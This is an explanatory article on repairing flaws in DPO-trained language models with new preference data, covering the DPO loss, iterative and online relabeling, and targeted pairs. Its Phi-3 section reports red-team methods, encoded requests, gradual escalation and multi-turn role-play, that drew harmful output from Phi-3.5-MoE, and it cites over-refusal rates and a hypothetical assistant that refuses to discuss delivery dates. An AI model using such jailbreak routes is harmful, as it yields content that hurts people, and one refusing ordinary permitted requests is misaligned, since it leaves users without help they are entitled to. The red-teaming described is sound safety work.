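# Correcting flaws in DPO-trained models by collecting new preference data

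## How DPO stores what it learned, and why a flaw cannot be repaired separately

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen answer that a judge labeled better and a rejected answer that the judge labeled worse. The judge may be a person, another language model or an automatic check. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

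DPO spread quickly, mostly because it takes less computing power and is easy to implement. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it, and discusses the preference data behind two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in controlled comparisons, but many developers accept the difference because DPO is simpler.

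When a DPO-trained model has a flaw, the usual response is to collect new preference pairs and train again. There are three main views on how to do this: label new samples from the model itself, write pairs that target the flaw, or bring back a separate preference model. What each approach can achieve depends on where DPO stores the preferences it learns, which is determined by its loss.

### From comparisons to a loss

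A language model $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each answer also has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

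Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these chances, and DPO relies on this. This model of preferences is an idealization. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that real preferences are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and that different annotators want different things.

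The other ingredient is the goal of RLHF. Developers look for a model whose answers have high reward on average, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far one model's answer distribution has moved from another's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or toward a single high-scoring answer.

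Rafailov and colleagues get from here to a loss on pairs in four steps.

1. The goal has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divides by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one:
$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$
Since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, computing it is impractical.

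2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives
$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

3. This expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model in place of $r$. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels.

4. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and training makes the observed labels as likely as possible. Write $d(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ the loss is
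$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_c) - \beta\, d(y_r)\big)$$

This is an ordinary classification loss, and no reward model appears in it. Something does play the part of the reward, though, namely the quantity that the loss compares between the two answers:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta\, d(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A DPO-trained model defines what Rafailov and colleagues call an implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model.

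### One pair, worked through

A training step on a pair raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The size of the step depends on a weight, $\sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_r) - \hat r(x, y_c)\big)$, which is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks it correctly.

The margin is the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss. At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the model comes to favor the bad answer by 20 nats relative to the reference, the loss rises to about 2.13 and the weight to 0.88. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, and 20 nats over a 200-token answer is about a 10% change in the probability of each token.) If the model instead comes to favor the good answer by 20 nats, the loss falls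 to about 0.13 and the weight to 0.12, and the pair has little further effect.

Because the margin is measured relative to the reference, it can be large even when the model still favors the bad answer. Suppose the reference model favored the bad answer by 30 nats, and training has cut that to 10. The margin is +20 and the weight is 0.12, exactly as in the successful case, but the model is still far more likely to give the bad answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, they found that the reference model gave the rejected answer the higher probability in roughly 45% of pairs, even when the reference had already been through preference training.

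Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated how low the loss must go before such a pair flips. If the reference favors the bad answer by $c$ nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. For the 30-nat pair, the loss must fall from 0.693 to about 0.049. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public set of human preferences. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had flipped fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. That model was small by current standards and trained on fixed data, but the formula for the loss threshold does not depend on model size. A wrong ranking also does not necessarily mean bad behavior, since the model may never produce either stored answer.

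Chen and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the labels reflect how often judges really prefer each answer. That optimum can still leave the bad answer ahead. With $\beta = 0.1$, a true reward lead of 2 shifts the balance by 20 nats, which is not enough to overturn the bad answer's 30-nat lead under the reference model. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the two methods optimize different objectives whenever the reference model is wrong by enough, which looks too strong given Chen and colleagues' result. But they do identify a real practical difficulty, which is that the loss keeps falling and the gradient keeps shrinking while the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round.

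### One set of weights for preference and behavior

In RLHF the learned preference sits in a network of its own. In DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues put it, the policy network "represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward." A developer can still read the preference, by running the trained model and the reference model on any answer and comparing the probabilities. Changing it is another matter. Swapping in a different reference model would change all the scores, but it would not change a single answer, because only $\pi_\theta$ generates text. For the preference to change in a way that users would notice, the probabilities in $\pi_\theta$ have to change, and in practice that means further training. (A system prompt or an output filter may hide a flaw, but the learned preference stays as it was.)

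The probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to one, so DPO training cannot raise the implicit reward of one answer without lowering it for others. A separate reward model can raise the reward of one answer and leave the others unchanged.

With RLHF, a developer can find and fix a mistake in the reward model before changing the model that users talk to. The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. A developer who suspects it is flawed can test it on pairs that show the flaw, collect better labels, retrain it and test it again. The developer must still rerun reinforcement learning with the corrected scores, which is expensive. With DPO, the new pairs change the behavior directly, and the developer learns whether they were the right pairs by looking at the retrained model. The two approaches to reward are otherwise similar. Razin, Lin and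 colleagues (2025) note in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an explicit reward model, as in RLHF, and an implicit one, as in DPO, can share the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they compute the reward.

Like DPO, two methods from robotics learn from preferences without training a separate reward network. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) puts the preference directly into the robot's policy, while *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) puts it into the robot's estimates of the long-run value of each action.

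### Offline, iterative and online collection

Developers who train again must decide when to collect new pairs and whose answers to include. In offline DPO, the original form, the whole dataset exists before training starts, and its answers may come from other models. In each round of iterative DPO, developers sample answers from the current model, have a judge label them, run DPO on the result, and repeat with the updated model. Online DPO draws new pairs at every training step.

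*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places offline and online DPO on one scale, based on the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the answers. Offline DPO never updates this model, and online DPO updates it after every step. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, using several update intervals. Accuracy on the Math500 test was 47.4% before training and 53.7% after offline DPO. It reached about 59% whether updates came every step or every 100 steps, so occasional updates worked about as well as constant ones on this task. The experiment measured general improvement, and a narrow flaw may respond differently.

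A related term, on-policy, describes where the answers come from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs generated by the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. In practice, the term overlaps with "online", and usage varies. *BPO* (2024) calls a method online if it trains on samples from any intermediate version of the model, and on-policy only if the samples always come from the current one. A developer can also get on-policy data without having a judge available during training, by sampling one batch of answers from the flawed model, labeling it, and then resuming DPO. This is a single round of iterative DPO and a natural way to correct a flaw.

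Each new round of DPO requires a choice of reference model. In the online DPO runs of *Humanline* (2025), both the trained model and the reference start each round from the latest checkpoint. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version that keeps the original reference throughout. The choice affects how strongly the new data initially corrects a flaw. Suppose the first round wrongly moved a pair 20 nats toward the bad answer. If the developer keeps the original reference, that pair enters the second round with a weight of 0.88. If the developer resets the reference to the flawed model, the margin returns to zero and the weight to 0.5, the same as for every other pair, because all pairs start equal when the two models are identical (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026). The implicit reward for every answer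 also returns to zero. The flaw remains, but it is now part of the reference, and the KL penalty keeps the model close to that reference.

### Kinds of flaw

Some flaws come from the preference labels. Raheja and Pochhi note that human and automatic judges tend to rate longer answers higher even when the quality is the same. A model trained on such labels learns to be wordy, so a customer who asks whether the shop is open on Sunday gets four paragraphs. Lambert mentions that GPT-4 and similar judges also tend to favor text that resembles their own. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that standard DPO often skews toward the majority when annotators disagree. In all these cases, the training worked as intended, and the fault lies in what the judges rewarded.

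Other flaws come from situations that the data left out. This is a failure of coverage, which is how well the collected answers represent the answers the trained model may come to give. For example, a recipe assistant whose preference pairs never included a user with a nut allergy might suggest ground almonds when such a user asks for a substitute for wheat flour. No pair trained that behavior directly, so it comes from the reference model and whatever carried over from training on other prompts.

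The loss can also produce a flaw from accurate labels. DPO rewards only the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, so training can succeed while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further. Researchers call the drop in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement. The lost probability may shift to an answer that no judge ever saw. For example, a delivery company might train its assistant to say "your parcel should arrive on Tuesday" rather than "your parcel will definitely arrive on Tuesday", and end up with an assistant that declines to discuss delivery dates.

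The same flaw can have different causes. A model may give long-winded answers because the judges preferred longer ones, which calls for different labels, or because the dataset had no questions best answered in one line, which calls for different prompts.

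## The case for relabeling the model's own answers

Iterative DPO can correct a flawed DPO model by training it on the answers it gives now. People who favor this method distrust old datasets because the model has changed since the data was collected and many of the answers came from other models.

### One round of iterative DPO

Suppose a shop's assistant answers simple questions at great length. One round of correction goes like this:

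1. The developer takes a set of prompts, such as real customer questions, and samples several answers to each from the current model. Sampling is random, so the answers differ. Of eight answers to "Are you open on Sunday?", seven might run to several paragraphs while one just gives the opening hours.
2. A judge scores or compares the answers.
3. The developer keeps the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected, and drops any prompt whose answers are too alike to rank.
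4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The developer samples from the updated model and begins again.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) shorten each round of data collection and training to a single step. The current model writes two answers to each prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and DPO makes one update. The larger model scores each pair in both orders and the two scores are averaged, because a language model's choice can depend on which answer comes first. The update treats the sampled answers and their labels as fixed data, so the loss is the same as in offline DPO and only the source of the pairs differs.

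The main reason to relabel the model's own answers is that its current mistakes then appear as rejected answers, which an old dataset cannot supply. For example, the delivery assistant that DPO accidentally taught to avoid discussing dates began refusing only after training on the stored pairs, so those pairs may not contain a single refusal. Fresh samples contain many, and a judge can mark them as worse. This matters because the DPO loss gives no direct signal about answers that are missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a stronger theorem, that a DPO update leaves a good answer's probability unchanged if the answer is in none of the pairs, and the same reasoning would apply to a bad answer. The theorem can't hold exactly for a neural network, because all answers share the same weights, and the delivery assistant's refusals are a counterexample.

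Whether relabeling works depends on the judge. If the shop assistant is long-winded because the original judge favored long answers, another round with the same judge will probably make the problem worse. A judge with different instructions can reverse the trend. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judging model to prefer shorter answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the answers were still better than those of the starting model. Their starting model had no preference training, so they were not correcting a flawed DPO model, but the experiment shows that the judge's instructions can directly change a model's behavior.

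### Choices within the method

Developers must sample at least two answers per prompt, and eight is common in work on mathematics. The number matters more when the flaw is frequent. If the assistant rambles nine times out of ten, two samples include both a good and a bad answer only 18% of the time, while eight samples do so 57% of the time. More samples also make the best answer better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests that most of the benefit of extra samples comes from this improvement, and points to earlier experiments in which pairing the best answer with a randomly chosen one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

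Another choice is whether to keep the original reference model or replace it after each round. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, always use the initial model, and contrast this with work by Tran and colleagues that uses the model from the previous round. The difference grows with the number of rounds. Suppose that every round reaches its exact optimum for the same reward $r$. With a fixed reference $\pi_0$, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$ however many rounds the developer runs. With a new reference each time, every round multiplies the previous model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so after $T$ rounds

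$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(T\, r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the same as a single round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. In the earlier pair, the bad answer started 30 nats ahead and DPO could shift the balance by only 20. Two rounds with a new reference each time shift it by 40 nats, which puts the good answer ahead. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way, so if the judge slightly overrates flattery, two rounds double the effect of that error.

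Developers can also choose whether to train on each batch of samples once or reuse it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied this choice with several methods other than DPO. Large batches slowed learning because they went out of date before the model had finished training on them. However, some reuse helped a method that imitates the best of several samples. With the same sampling budget, two updates per sample worked better than one, but many more updates made the results worse because they kept the model close to its earlier version.

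New pairs can be collected in occasional rounds or at every training step, and the two did about equally well in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. Rounds are easier to organize when the judges are people, who can't keep up with a training run. For automatic judges, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes a compromise in which one process generates new samples while another trains on the previous ones.

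### The experiments of 2024

Xiong and colleagues gave iterative DPO a theoretical basis. They noted that offline methods need a dataset covering the whole space of prompts and answers to guarantee finding the best model, and that this space is far too large to cover. With their iterative version, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a 34.79% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, higher than many larger models. This benchmark uses a language model to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline.

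Guo and colleagues compared online and offline DPO on summarizing posts and on two dialogue tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries 63.74% of the time and the offline model's 7.69% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The figures were 58.60% and 20.20% for helpfulness, and 60.26% and 3.84% for harmlessness. On summaries, offline DPO peaked early and then got sharply worse from around step 3,500, while online DPO kept improving.

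These are large differences, but the two models also differed in who labeled their data. A much larger language model labeled the online model's data, while the offline model learned from human labels collected earlier. Some of the gap could come from better labels. The source of the labels probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because reinforcement learning from AI feedback did poorly in the same study. When raters chose among four models' summaries, they picked the online DPO model's 58% of the time and the reinforcement learning model's 3% of the time.

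To find out when fresh samples help, Tajwar and colleagues built artificial tasks in which the ideal answer was either rare or common under the starting model. In one task the ideal answer was the shortest, which the model rarely produced. In another it was close to the average length of 203 tokens, which the model produced often. On-policy DPO clearly beat offline DPO on the first task, and all methods did about equally well on the second. The DPO comparison covered only these length tasks and a toy problem with sequences of ten tokens. On more realistic data, the researchers tested on-policy sampling with other methods, and it helped there too.

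This suggests that fresh samples matter most when the model shows a flaw nearly always, which is also when good answers are hardest to sample. Excess length is easier to correct because every batch contains some answers that are a bit shorter than the others, so the model can move toward short answers in small steps. A model that always invents a source when it doesn't know one may have no such steps to take.

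*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides the most careful comparison. Its online and offline models learned from the same labels. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and labeled a fixed set of pairs. The offline model trained directly on these pairs. For the online model, the researchers first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label fresh samples. Both models used IPO, a close relative of DPO that replaces the classification loss with a squared error. On four public datasets, the online model generally performed better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its peak performance was always higher.

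Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

- **Coverage.** The online model sees a wider range of answers. The researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline model on them in shuffled order. On most datasets this hardly helped, although the answers were identical. In the original order, the same pairs reproduce the online run exactly. So it matters that the model meets each answer at about the time it would produce it. The timing need not be perfect, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.
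- **Answer quality.** The stored answers may simply be worse. But offline training on pairs from the finished online model, which was much better, gave only a slight improvement over the starting model.
- **Ranking accuracy.** The separate preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the offline model did. Among offline models, however, better ranking went with little or no improvement in the answers.
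- **The form of the loss.** Perhaps the trouble is that IPO and DPO push rejected answers down. A loss that only raises the better of two answers still left a gap on most datasets, though here the shuffled online data nearly closed it.
- **Model size.** Larger models, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly and did not remove it.

The evidence against some of these explanations is not conclusive. The coverage explanation did fairly well on one dataset, did well with the simpler loss, and did better as the models grew. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. The online methods also used a separate preference model, which may account for much of their advantage.

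The most useful finding for correcting flaws is that models trained offline ranked 60 to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while models trained online did slightly worse than chance but still wrote better answers. Offline training also lowered the probability of the chosen answers the most. A developer who checks a correction by testing whether the model now ranks the new pairs correctly may therefore reach the wrong conclusion. The developer needs to sample answers to see whether the flaw is still there.

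When Tang and colleagues varied the offline data, the datasets that worked best had at least one answer in each pair from the model about to be trained. Pairs of an answer from that model and one from a slightly improved model did better than pairs from two improved models. This supports using the flawed model's own answers, though the better answer in each pair could come from somewhere else.

### Two challenges from 2025

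Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that a model's own answers can be the wrong data to train on. They gave each of three models a round of DPO, either on stored answers from the UltraFeedback dataset or on the model's own answers. The same automatic judge labeled both, so the labels were not a confound. They then ran a second round. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

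| Model | Before | Stored answers | Own answers | Stored, then stored | Stored, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Llama did much better with its own answers. Zephyr, which started without preference training, did better with stored answers in the first round and with its own in the second. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, got worse when it trained on its own answers, even after a round on stored ones.

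Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. At first the model rarely produces a good answer, so it needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it writes reasonably well, it benefits more from high-quality answers. They tested this by training Zephyr on answers from Llama, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points and the stored answers raised it by 12.7. In the second round, after training on stored answers, Llama's answers raised it by 8.6 points and the stored answers by 3.0.

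They also offer a quick test for deciding which data to use. A judge compares the model's own answers with the stored ones on the same prompts, and if the model's answers win more than half the time, the developer should train on those. Llama's answers won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, so the test's recommendations match the first-round results. The test failed once, after Zephyr had been trained for a round on its own answers. Zephyr's answers then won 58% of comparisons, but it still gained more from stored data.

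The other challenge is evidence that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than that of the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had not yet had preference training, and varied the quality of each answer separately, as scored by a large reward model. When the rejected answer was always the worst available, improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Varying the rejected answer while always choosing the best one moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. In a further comparison, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap within pairs stayed about the same, while a wider gap with identical chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

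This is a problem for the relabeling view, whose main argument concerns the rejected answers. It also suggests that relabeling can help only so much, because if both answers come from the flawed model, the chosen one can be no better than the best of a few samples.

The study goes further and argues that, with high-quality chosen answers from elsewhere and rejected answers from the current model, DPO nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning, which simply trains a model to reproduce good answers. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight close to one half. The update then lowers the log-probability of random samples from the model, and on average this has no effect, because

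$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

Only the push toward the chosen answers and a small penalty for leaving the reference model remain. The experimental results are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers. On a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

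### How the relabeling view holds up

Defenders can answer the first challenge with Sun and colleagues' own table. A DPO-trained model has already been through preference training, so the closest matches in the table are Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained with DPO, and Zephyr after its round on stored data. Both gained far more from their own answers. Llama gained 9.4 points against 3.1 in the first round, and Zephyr gained 12.5 against 3.0 in the second. This doesn't hold for every model, as Phi-2 shows. A model that writes well in general may also still write badly on the prompts that trigger its flaw, so it would make sense to run the comparison test on those prompts.

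The second challenge relies on the result about supervised fine-tuning, which assumes that the rejected answers are random samples. But in iterative DPO, the judge picks the worst sample as the rejected answer. The gradients no longer cancel, because the rejected answers share whatever the judge disliked. If the judge consistently rejects rambling, the update pushes the model away from rambling.

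Another result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes this clearer. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two are independent, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is half as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its reference probability multiplied by $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, before normalization. Real training moves in this direction but stops well short of the optimum. If a flaw is equally common on both sides, the ratio is 1 and DPO leaves it alone. If the flaw is on neither side, as when an old dataset has no examples of a new flaw, the ratio is zero divided by zero and the formula doesn't determine what happens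 to it. The experiments on answer quality measured general performance, where almost any rejected answer is bad in some way. For a specific flaw, it should matter more whether the rejected answers show it, though the study didn't test this.

The two kinds of data also seem to work well together in practice. Mixing 10% on-policy data into the stored pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, and from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were weak. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. The researchers kept the share low, citing the 2024 report on Tülu 3 for the warning that too much on-policy data can make training unstable and hurt performance. Overall, the evidence supports including the flawed model's own answers among the rejected ones, but gives much less reason to require that the chosen answers come from it too.

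### Repeated rounds on mathematics

Mathematics suits iterative DPO because a program can check the final answers. This makes labels easy to get and mostly correct, so the experiments show what repeated rounds can do without much interference from labeling errors. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 8,000 problems. In each of six rounds they sampled solutions, paired correct ones with incorrect ones and ran DPO. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Two models that other groups had trained from the same start with reinforcement learning scored 48.8 and 47.7. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, so it's fair to call the methods equal here despite these small differences. The whole process took about a day on four A800 processors. One of the reinforcement learning runs used 32 faster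 processors for a day and a half, and the other used eight for a day.

When progress had nearly stopped after three rounds, Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and finally to 1.2, and the scores rose again. A higher temperature makes less likely answers come up more often. A developer whose corrections stall could try the same thing, since the judge has little to compare when the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

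The starting model made a large difference. A single round with automatically checked answers raised the average score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on four tests from 56.7 to 63.0, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4 to 25.7. On one of the tests, Llama solved 48% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, which should have provided plenty of usable pairs, so a shortage of correct answers doesn't fully explain its small gain. The researchers also found that the base model already used the phrases their final model used to check its own work, and that DPO had mostly strengthened existing behavior. They conclude that DPO explores too little to keep improving a model over long training runs.

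## The case for writing pairs aimed at a known flaw

Relabeling is limited to answers that the current model writes. Suppose 2% of the questions to a recipe assistant mention a nut allergy, and the assistant suggests nuts in half of its answers to them. If the developer samples 10,000 pairs from ordinary traffic, 200 of them concern allergies, and only about 100 are mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the flaw and the other doesn't. The other 9,900 carry no direct signal about the flaw. If the assistant suggests nuts in every answer to the allergy questions, there are no mixed pairs.

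Supporters of targeted pairs prefer to diagnose the flaw first and then write pairs that address it. A developer who chooses the prompts and answers can make every pair a mixed one and can include good answers that the model never gives. However, this approach requires somebody to know what the flaw is.

### The workflow

Developers first collect failures, which may come from user complaints, automatic checks or people who attack the model on purpose. They then group the failures by cause, because failures that look alike can need different data. The recipe assistant may overlook an allergy that the user mentioned three messages earlier, or it may not have learned that marzipan contains almonds. Pairs built from long conversations would help with the overlooked allergy but not with the missing knowledge about marzipan.

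For each prompt, the developer needs an answer with the flaw, usually one the model gave, and an answer without it. The better answer can come from a person, a stronger model, or the same model with a different prompt. The developer then runs DPO on a mix of these pairs and general preference data, so that the model doesn't train only on pairs about the flaw.

The next step is to retest the assistant to check that it handles allergies in prompts it never trained on, still suggests almonds to people who can eat them, and writes recipes as well as before.

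### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft used this workflow on Phi-3, a series of models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters that it released in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle with five stages:

1. The training team assembled safety data. It took public preference datasets, replaced some of the answers with new ones from GPT-4, and added its own datasets on problems that testers had reported.
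2. It mixed the safety data with ordinary preference data and used the mixture for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
3. It tested the resulting models for safety and general quality, and chose release candidates.
4. A separate red team, whose job is to attack models, tried to get harmful output from the candidates.
5. The weaknesses found in both sets of tests determined what data to collect next.

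The team went through this cycle several times. The red team played two kinds of user. One simply asked for harmful content, either in a single message or in a conversation that GPT-4 conducted automatically. The other used known tricks, such as encoding the request or starting with harmless questions and escalating gradually. When the red team reported a risk, the training team built a dataset about that risk and used the data for supervised fine-tuning or DPO, whichever was more effective.

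Microsoft then used the red team's prompts to compare models from before and after several rounds. Harmful output fell by 75% on average. Microsoft also tested the final models on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
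| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma (7B) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Microsoft describes Llama 3 as comparable to Phi-3-medium but slightly better. That seems generous to Phi-3, since Llama refused more of the unsafe prompts and only a fifth as many of the safe ones. Without XSTest scores from before the cycle, it is hard to tell how many of Phi-3's unnecessary refusals the fixes caused.

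The 75% figure is good evidence that the process as a whole worked, but it doesn't show how much the targeted pairs contributed. The process combined supervised fine-tuning and DPO over several rounds, and Microsoft reports no run that repeated the training without the red team's data. The test prompts also came from the team whose reports had guided the fixes, so they probably make the repaired models look better than they are.

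Some attacks still worked on Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual model that Microsoft announced in August 2024. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but when testers drew it into role-play over several messages, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages they tried.

Microsoft kept using the approach. The red team spent two weeks attacking Phi-4, and the company ran further rounds of safety training on the problems the team found (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). For Phi-4-Mini, Microsoft again built datasets from the red team's feedback and also machine-translated its safety data into more languages (*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, 2025).

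### Keeping the rest of the answer the same

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways besides the flaw, and DPO can learn from any of them. A simplified model makes this precise. Suppose an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of features $\phi(y)$, such as its length or whether it mentions nuts, minus a normalizing term. At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half, so the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the feature weights is

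$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(y_c) - \phi(y_r)\big]$$

Each feature therefore moves in proportion to its average difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen recipes avoid nuts but are also 40 words longer on average than the rejected ones, the first update pushes the model toward both avoiding nuts and writing longer recipes.

Even when average length is balanced, a model can still learn to favor longer answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) draws on an analysis by Moya and colleagues, who show that an irrelevant feature can also gain weight because it is correlated with a relevant one. If the answers that fix the flaw most thoroughly also tend to be the longest, length still gains some weight. *Style-Debiased DPO* adds pairs that state the same fact in different styles, which can cancel the average difference but not the correlation.

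A more direct approach is to start from the flawed answer and change as little as possible. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, lightly revised answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each original answer became the rejected one, and its revision became the chosen one. These revisions aimed at general quality, but the same procedure can target one flaw. *StageWell* (2026), which introduces a collection of Chinese support dialogues, does this by instructing the rewriting model to improve a single designated quality and preserve the meaning. If the rewriting model could make other improvements too, the pair would mix a better tone with added detail and extra length, and it would be impossible to tell which of these the trained model had learned.

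*DCRM* (2025) turns this idea into a score for pairs. It divides the reward gap between the two answers by a measure of how much they differ overall, based on the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other and the difference in their probabilities under the reference model. A high score means that most of the difference is the kind the developer wants.

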